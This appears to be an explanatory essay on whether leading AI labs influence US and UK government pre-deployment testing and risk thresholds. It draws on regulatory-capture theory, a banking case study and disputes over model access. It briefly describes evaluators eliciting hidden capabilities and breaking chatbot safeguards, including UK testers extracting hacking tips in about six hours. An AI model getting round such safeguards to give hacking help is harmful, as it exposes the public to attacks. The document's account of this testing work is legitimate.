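# Company Influence over Government AI Tests and Risk Thresholds

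## Who tests frontier AI models for governments, and what critics say about it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments start by testing models from a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which people in the field call the leading labs. Since 2023 the American and British governments have run small offices that examine these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which officials examine a model before its developer releases it.

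In both countries, the companies take part by agreement. They lend their models and help officials work out how to run the tests and what results should count as dangerous. Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules toward its own benefit. Others see engineers and officials working together on a hard measurement problem, or a government that remains in control.

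### The testing bodies

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and focused it more on AI's commercial potential, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

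CAISI's remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models. It cannot compel a company to do anything. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI, shortly before the renaming, "We're not going to regulate it." Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the labs is legally required even to listen to CAISI.

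The wider government does have power over models. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked technology only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, those tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people who had influence with the president.

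CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report goes too far in saying that CAISI no longer publishes its research, since NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on a Chinese model that came out in August 2026 and a draft guide from November. But Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, and Congress began asking why in August.

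Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was set up in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests whether models help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, how they affect people and society, and how well their safeguards hold up. It too lacks direct regulatory power, but it seems to carry more weight than CAISI. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's access to models still depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let UK AISI test their new models, which was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

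The US national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, are Department of Energy research centers. They have the weapons expertise and classified information needed for serious tests in areas such as nuclear knowledge. CAISI's unclassified evaluations cannot draw on either. The laboratories have no authority to approve or forbid a commercial model. CAISI coordinates with the Department of Energy, and specialists from across the government advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce.

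The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, gained its role in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for a classified benchmark of cyber ability and lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies cannot refuse that label, but it does not by itself stop a release, because the order creates no licensing requirement.

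The American testing agreements came in two batches:

- **29 August 2024.** OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records.
- **5 May 2026.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI, which reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased.

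By May 2026 the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also had new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three newer agreements from its website without explanation.

### What happens in a test

When a company is about to release an AI model, a government may worry that the model could help amateurs create pathogens or nerve agents, or break into computer networks. Tests of frontier models cover these subjects.

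The officials start with a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do regardless of what its developer permits. The least expensive kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One might contain two hundred questions on string tension and slipping pins, with an answer key by a professional tuner. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of roughly its first year of work, describes using a second language model to grade open-ended answers of this kind against rubrics written by experts. The institute calibrates that grader against human marks. The resulting score applies only to those two hundred questions. Accuracy across the wider range of similar questions may differ, and NIST recommends calculating it separately, as ExecutiveGov reported.

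Results also depend on how testers question the model. A casual question about a flat treble may get a vague reply, while the same model may do far better with worked examples in the prompt, software that measures pitch, and some extra training on tuning manuals. The effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to the most a determined user could draw out of a model. Testers who refine their prompts on the same questions they later score will overstate the model's ability, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

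The company may have added safeguards by training its model to refuse piano questions and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Testers want a version without safeguards, to measure the model's underlying ability, and the release version, to see how much work it takes to get past the safeguards.

None of this shows that the model would help a real amateur tune a piano. To find that out, the testers recruit people who have never done it and randomly assign them to two groups, one with the model and the internet and the other with only the internet. The difference in results is the uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define such studies as measuring the effect of AI on human performance relative to a status quo, usually by randomized trial. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, the success rates are 30 and 20 percent, an uplift of ten percentage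 points. With groups that small, chance could easily produce such a gap.

Someone then has to decide whether ten points is enough to cross a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need extra protection or review. The model would fall well short of a threshold that required half of all amateurs to succeed, but the same data would put it over a threshold that required amateurs to succeed a third more often than they would with a search engine. The AI Security Institute wants to settle in advance which results would cross each threshold, and it wants testers and companies to share a standard for thresholds.

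Lack of time limits how thorough the testers can be. The institute can run automated tests in a few days, but checking and reporting the results brings the total to one to two weeks. Full expert probing and uplift studies can take several weeks, which is hard to fit in when a release is close. The institute thought the science was too new for its tests to certify any system as safe.

American methods are also still in draft. CAISI invited public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 and on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that November. The comment period for the uplift guide closes on 22 February 2027.

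The dispute is over who makes the judgments a test requires: which questions to ask, how hard to push the model, whom to recruit, what to compare them with, and where to set the risk threshold.

### The critics' argument

Critics rarely set their case out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Governments depend on the labs whose models they test.
2. This dependence lets the labs shape the tests and the thresholds.
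3. The standards that governments later adopt fit those labs better than they fit other developers, such as start-ups or the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
4. The fit comes from the labs' influence and harms the public. It is not simply what an independent body of experts would have chosen.

Hardly anyone disputes that government testers depend on companies, which can withhold their models, but this dependence does not automatically give companies influence over the tests. UK AISI works independently to some extent. It designs its tests and settles the form of its report before it receives a model, and it seeks guarantees that companies will not log its questions. But it also wants regular technical discussions with the company's specialists before and during testing. Former government evaluators were among those who told the Associated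 Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies appear to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols, though this does not show that they have done so.

A close fit between the standards and the leading labs could also have an innocent explanation. Officials who write rules for the most capable models will study those models, and the leading labs make them.

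The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about cause and harm, which is the hardest to prove because it compares the existing rules with rules that nobody wrote. Ordinary technical cooperation could leave much the same record, since a model's developers know it best and a wholly independent panel would have called them too. Control by the government itself is another possible explanation. Officials recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. But political control can coexist with deference to industry, and some critics of the reporting arrangement fear that the White House will mute the center's findings for the industry's sake.

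Critics who make this charge want different remedies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for seeing no need for regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a left-right coalition wants the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, which the big companies have read but most open-source developers have not. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opposes compulsory government tests, partly because they could help American developers "thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture".

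Those on the other side tend to dispute one of the premises without addressing the word "capture". The AI Security Institute holds that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, though it is describing its own work. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, considers voluntary testing by CAISI sufficient and expects any compulsory checkpoint to become a political tool for the government of the day. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, another think tank, also sees the state as holding the power. In a post that appears in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), he objected that the NSA labels models by a benchmark companies "can't see or contest". If he is right, the labs have little influence over that threshold, but it covers only cyber ability,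 and his objection does not apply to the biological, chemical and nuclear tests.

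## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

Scholars disagree about how much evidence is needed to call an industry's influence regulatory capture. Some infer capture from who benefits from a rule. Others require proof that the industry tried to change the rule in its favor and succeeded, which is much harder to supply. The choice of definition matters for AI testing because the leading labs talk to government testers and have a lot of money at stake in the results. Under a loose definition, those two facts are already most of the evidence needed to show capture.

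### From who gains to who intended it

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, though readers have associated the article with the idea ever since.

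Stigler began from the state's power to coerce. An industry can ask the state for cash, for control over the entry of new rivals, for action against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or for help in fixing prices. Cash attracts new firms, which then share it. A barrier to entry keeps the gains among existing firms, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek one. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that licensed American airlines, which had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

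He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation among the 48 states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits a struggle between farmers and railroads. But road quality represented the public's interest in undamaged highways, so the limits seem to have partly served the public too.

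Stigler also did not think that politics always favors the biggest firms. Under the oil import program of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. An industry can therefore capture a rule even if its largest firms don't benefit the most.

Stigler's argument is weakest where it infers a policy's purpose from its effects. He later wrote that analysts should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

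Later economists tried to explain how the influence works. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models in which politicians rely on an agency that knows more about a firm than they do, which gives the firm a reason to influence what the agency reports. It also covers jobs for former officials, lobbying with information, and coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later article, draws on this review to define capture as a process by which regulated firms "influence and manipulate" their supervisors' decisions. "Manipulate" suggests more than giving advice, but the definition gives no way to distinguish manipulation from advice.

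Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. On their definition, an industry has captured a regulation when its own deliberate efforts have turned the rule, or the way officials apply it, away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and have done so "consistently or repeatedly". Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- Offer an account of the public interest that is specific enough for other people to show it wrong.
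- Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They insist on intent because an industry can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator. The benefit may come from coincidence, official error or bureaucratic drift, or the rule may serve both the public and the industry. A motive is not enough to prove capture, since nearly every regulated company has one. They show how easily scholars forget this with an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with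 a stake in the matter predicted capture, not what the commission went on to do.

Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases of capture. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they think comes closest to a full demonstration, they consider proof of the airlines' part elusive. The problem is worse in AI testing, where much of the record is confidential or classified, so a lack of documents showing intent may only mean that outsiders cannot get them. It is therefore sensible to treat the charge as unproven rather than false.

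The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as the standard and asking whether special interests have moved policy away from them. That helps less with CAISI, because its testing rests on voluntary agreements. A critic of its tests needs another standard, such as an independent estimate of how capable a model must be to make a biological attack appreciably more likely.

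### Two directions and many degrees

Stigler worried about companies that want more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Both could happen in AI testing. A lab trying to keep rivals out would favor tests too expensive for a start-up, while a lab seeking weaker rules would favor cheap tests and high thresholds. Critics who accuse the labs of capture need to say which kind they mean, because evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

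Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule but still leaves the public better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it altogether. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common and complain that writers on the subject recommend deregulation too quickly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes roughly the argument they criticize. Citing Stigler, he warns that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he counts this among his reasons for relying on general law instead of new statutes for AI. Even if he is right about the influence, a weakly captured testing program might still catch dangerous models that nobody would otherwise examine.

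### Influence through information and culture

A company can sway officials by shaping what they know, without paying or threatening them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this information capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* A company may share facts selectively or steer attention toward some problems and away from others. It may also send an agency more material than anyone there can absorb, a tactic for which they cite Wagner (2009). A lab that delivered thousands of pages of test logs a few days before a release would overwhelm government testers in this way, whether or not it meant to.

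Cultural capture is subtler because the official may not notice it happening. In Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, who belong to their social circles, or who have higher status. Government evaluators who admire a lab's researchers might accept the lab's idea of a realistic test without asking whether a different one would be better.

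When officials come to share a company's outlook, Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if the company had deliberately cultivated that outlook for its own benefit and the public had lost by it. Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence lead to a policy outcome against the public interest, and they accept that companies may simply take advantage of existing social ties. This is probably the most important disagreement for AI testing, because a small pool of specialists could come to think alike without anyone planning it. The public could be just as badly served either way, but if nobody planned it, there is less reason to blame the labs and more reason to look at whom the government hires and consults.

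### What does not count

Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives officials technical knowledge they lack. Such advice becomes a problem only when it moves a rule away from the public interest. Failed lobbying, however crude, is not capture under their definition because it did not change the outcome.

Rules that happen to suit large firms are harder to classify. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes an example from the economist Sam Peltzman. The United States requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large, established drug makers can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Because a rule can protect the public and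 also hurt small competitors, an AI test that costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs OpenAI puts the start-up at a real disadvantage but does not by itself prove capture.

Three invented cases show where the definitions part ways.

**A lab shows that a test understates its model.** Government testers report that a model solves 30 percent of a set of laboratory problems. The lab finds that the testing software cut off long answers, and the corrected score is 55 percent. The correction makes the model look more dangerous and gives the government a better measurement. None of the definitions gives good grounds for calling this capture, even if the lab also benefits from the higher score. The lab's behavior over time would matter more than this one correction. If it reported only the errors that made its models look too dangerous, the testers would get a biased picture even if every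 report were true.

If a lab asks an agency to drop a test and the agency refuses, the lobbying has failed. If the agency agrees because the answers have leaked onto the internet and the model has memorized them, it has taken good technical advice. The troubling case is when the test was sound, the result was bad for the lab, and the agency dropped the test anyway. Wei and colleagues could call that capture if a critic showed that the lab's request caused the decision and that the public was worse off as a result. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the lab knew the test was sound, and a single episode would hardly meet their requirement that capture be "consistent or repeated".

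**A lab proposes a threshold just above its current model.** Suppose that amateurs succeed at a dangerous task 20 percent of the time with a search engine and 30 percent of the time with the lab's model. The lab proposes to require extra protection once a model raises the figure to 35 percent, and the government agrees. This threshold may be reasonable, because a threshold should sit above models that are safe enough to release, and the current model may be one of them. Stigler's method, applied literally, would still find capture, because the lab gains by avoiding the extra protection. A critic therefore needs an estimate of the right threshold from experts who have never seen the model's score. If they also arrive at about 35 percent, the lab's proposal did little harm. If they say 25 percent, the lab's interest differs from the public's, and it matters whether the lab knew its own result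 when it chose the number. The case for capture would be much stronger if the lab later tried to raise the threshold to 45 percent as the next model approached 35.

### Two studies of AI companies' influence

Researchers have begun to study AI companies' influence on policy, though neither of the two main attempts looks at government testing in particular.

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two sessions were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from civil society in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy.

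| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' regard for technical experts and executives | 7 |
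| Media capture | Influencing journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, personal gifts | 4 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, private regulator capture, public relations | Hiring across the government–industry line, social ties, pressure on auditors and standards bodies, public campaigns | 3 to 6 each |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official work | 1 |
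| Information overload | Sending more than officials can assess | 1 |

Wei and colleagues set aside private threats as less relevant to the United States.

The high count for agenda-setting matters for testing because some interviewees worried that companies were choosing the measures of safety or offering their own voluntary policies as a template for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new costs and force competitors to do the same. Yet most interviewees did not think that US AI policy was captured. The majority feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of those three thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

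These counts reflect what a small group of informed outsiders considered important, not how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. The table of suggestions may have prompted some answers, and people who knew the companies from inside might have given different ones. The interviews also took place before the first US testing agreements of August 2024. The answers about what AI regulation should achieve are probably less dated than the counts. The interviewees named 14 different goals, and only preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, was mentioned in more than seven. Anyone applying the Carpenter and Moss standard must first define the public interest, and the experts did not agree on it.

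*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, draws on news coverage and sorts 27 mechanisms of capture into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest (such as officials' stakes in companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law (including bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers), and influence over knowledge and public debate.

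They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits. Two people read and labeled each article. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and agreed on final labels.

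That set contains 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. The most common groups of mechanisms were influence over public debate and evasion of the law. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of those from Reuters, so the combined totals depend heavily on the choice of articles and are a poor measure of how common lobbying is. The labels are also much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One covers officials who repeat industry arguments, whether or not a company persuaded them. Another covers companies that disregard existing law, which need not involve influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure the extent of capture or its causes, yet they conclude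 that it shows capture's "breadth and depth", which is more than their data can support. The taxonomy is a useful guide to where one might look for capture, but applying it to AI testing requires other evidence, because technical discussions between labs and evaluators seldom make the news and the Reuters sample omits August 2024.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Researchers have measured the effect of company influence in banking, but not yet in AI policy. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses. Older rules put loans into broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models, once supervisors had approved each one, to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate,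 the less capital the bank needed.

Approval came at different times for different groups of loans, and Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the delay as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, but only one estimate would affect a capital requirement. The estimates should have been about equal because they were for the same firm.

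Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected their capital requirements. If a bank whose requirement didn't depend on the estimate put a firm's risk of default at 1 percent, a bank whose requirement did would typically have reported between 0.71 and 0.78 percent. For a typical borrower, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the rules had used actual default rates, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital on these loans, 76 percent more than they had to hold.

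The gap was wider at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans in question, which suggests they knew the risk. But they do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, because the figures for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new system. The error was worst in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

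Large banks gained most, because the new approach was so expensive to run that only they adopted it. They increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the old approach. So a rule that relied on companies' own measurements weakened protection and helped the biggest firms.

It is less clear whether this was capture. In practice, the rule required less capital than the regulator intended, and the pattern of incentives suggests that the banks were responsible. The study is strong evidence that banks bent the rule when applying it, but it does not examine whether they had lobbied for the right to use their own models, and it provides no evidence about who designed the rule. It also leaves open whether the extra lending had benefits that offset the risk. Governments may have had their own reasons for leniency. *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a later review by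 Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), observes that national regulators weigh financial stability against the competitiveness of their own banks. A similar concern could influence a government that wants its AI companies to win.

The comparison with AI is limited because German supervisors could eventually see which borrowers defaulted across a huge number of loans, while AI testers have only a handful of models and no comparable record of attacks to check their predictions against. Waiting for attacks to provide that record would be too dangerous. But researchers could still use a similar method. They could compare how a lab scores the same model when a high score would trigger extra safeguards and when the score has no consequences, or compare the lab's score with that of an outside team that had the same access and time.

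### Evidence for and against capture in AI testing

Regulatory capture is worth investigating when labs and officials meet, when staff move between them, or when a government standard resembles a company's own policy, but these facts do little to prove it. The following would be stronger evidence.

Evidence for capture:

- Drafts or minutes show that an agency had chosen a test or threshold and loosened it after a lab objected, without a sound technical reason.
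- Company documents show that a lab knew its model's score and picked a threshold to stay below it.
- Experts without ties to the labs, working from the same information about the threat, set a clearly stricter threshold.
- Officials raise a threshold more than once as the leading models approach it, though the estimate of the danger has not changed.
- A lab's models score lower on dangerous abilities when the result has consequences than when it has none.
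- An agency accepts an argument from a leading lab that it rejected when a small developer or an academic made it.
- Labs press for a costly requirement that adds little safety, and their messages show that they expect it to keep rivals out.

Evidence against capture:

- Independent experts who have not seen the labs' scores or proposals arrive at much the same tests and thresholds.
- The agency regularly refuses the labs' requests, or publishes results that damage them.
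- Labs report errors that make their models look more dangerous about as readily as errors that make them look less so.
- Officials settled the standard before they consulted the labs, or adopted it over the labs' objections.
- Records trace a change to the White House, an intelligence agency or another part of government that acted for its own reasons and not at a lab's request.
- Small developers and outside safety researchers, given a real chance to comment, asked for the same rule.

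## How government testers depend on the companies for access, information and staff

American and British testers need the leading labs' models, the labs' knowledge of how they built them, and people who have worked on such systems, so the critics' first premise is right to that extent. But a company has less influence over its tester when the same government can block its products, as the American government did in 2026.

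### What the agreements promise

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 were memorandums of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do but usually are not legally binding. NIST said that, besides early access, they provided for "collaborative research" on how to evaluate abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The US institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

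The phrase "collaborative research" covers both designing the measurement and fixing the product. A regulator would normally be wary of designing a test with the company that has to take it, but the wording is less suspicious coming from NIST, because it is a measurement agency and has worked with industry on standards for more than a century.

Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the agreements went further than those commitments because they let officials review the models. They were still voluntary, and NIST announced no penalty for a company that withheld a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed testing "at the national level" in a statement quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety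 Institute*. He may have preferred one federal tester to differing state rules, but he cited only "many reasons" and American leadership.

When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed security testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

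In 2024 officials described their aim as safe and trustworthy AI. In 2026 they wrote about national security and understanding "the state of international AI competition", and no longer mentioned working with Britain. The newer agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Officials said they had drafted the terms flexibly so that they could respond quickly as models improve. They still described any product improvements resulting from the tests as voluntary, so a company with a bad result can decide what to do about it.

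These differences are between two press releases, and the contracts themselves may differ less. Still, officials apparently could reopen the terms when their priorities changed, which suggests that the agency has some bargaining power. What the labs asked for in return is unknown.

No text of the agreements appears to be public, and the announcements omit most of the terms an outsider would want to check, including how many days a tester gets before release, whether a company must supply the final version of its model, whether it can see or edit the report, and how either side can end the arrangement. A company that can edit the report, for example, would have far more influence than one that only receives a copy.

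### What a company can hold back

Time is the easiest thing for companies to withhold from testers. Even UK AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking, so a lab that provides a model five days before release has technically given pre-deployment access but left too little time for most of the work.

A lab can also choose which version to share. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers may spend their two weeks on a copy that differs from the one the public gets. If the final round of training makes the model better at chemistry, the testers' score is out of date. They may have to rely on the company to tell them how much has changed.

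Copies without safeguards matter even more. Suppose that a model can answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions correctly but its release version refuses 95 of them. Testers who have only that version will see at most five correct answers. They might get past the refusals themselves. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's specialists took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. But breaking safeguards leaves less time for measuring ability, and a partial break may reveal only part of what the model can do. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, but that wording leaves open which models they kept back.

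If a lab withdrew altogether, the government could no longer examine the lab's model before release. Officials could still use the released product as ordinary customers, but its safeguards would be on, and the public would already be exposed to any problems they found. The lab would lose free testing by specialists with access to secrets it cannot buy. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models' safeguards, says of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." The lab would also lose the chance to tell customers that a government had examined its model.

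In the United States it would risk something worse, government restrictions on who can use the models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

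A voluntary agreement with a government that can issue such a directive is only partly voluntary. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI when the directive arrived, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing two days earlier. The episode gives labs good reason to fear the government, but it also suggests that cooperating with CAISI does little to protect them.

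### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain has no comparable power over American companies, so UK AISI is a clearer example of a government tester's dependence on them. Leading developers agreed on testing with governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute was still failing to test most leading models before release. That June, Anthropic let it examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. MeriTalk reported that the British testers shared their results with the American institute, so at that stage the Americans were relying on British access.

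The AI Security Institute's access to models then improved. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits.

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British government's AI testing institute access to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations did get access. That same week Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency an older model, Mythos 5. British officials feared that American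 labs were turning protectionist. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to let the institute test the model.

Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

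An administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, so any such policy had not previously shut the British out. American testers may always have gone first but finished sooner in those cases, or the official may have been describing a new policy as an old one.

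On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, and that American developers could again give Britain early access without repercussions at home. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, included no confirmation from the White House or either company.

This looks much more like state power than company power. American officials made the request and then apparently withdrew it, while British officials could do little except complain. But nobody has published the request, and it is not clear whether Anthropic had received it before launching Mythos 5.1. Its announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners, which suggests that officials were already involved. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to hold back. But it had lost two products to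 a government directive in June, so it was unlikely to treat a White House request in September as optional.

The episode only partly supports the critics' argument. UK AISI's access was as fragile as they would expect, since a few decisions in Washington and San Francisco were enough to remove it. But a third party exploited that fragility for national reasons, and the labs did not obviously use it to get easier tests or higher thresholds.

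### What only the developer knows

Testers can have access to a model for weeks and still know little about how the developer built it. The developer knows what went into the training data, how earlier versions performed, what its own staff found, which tools and prompts get the best performance from the model, and how customers use it.

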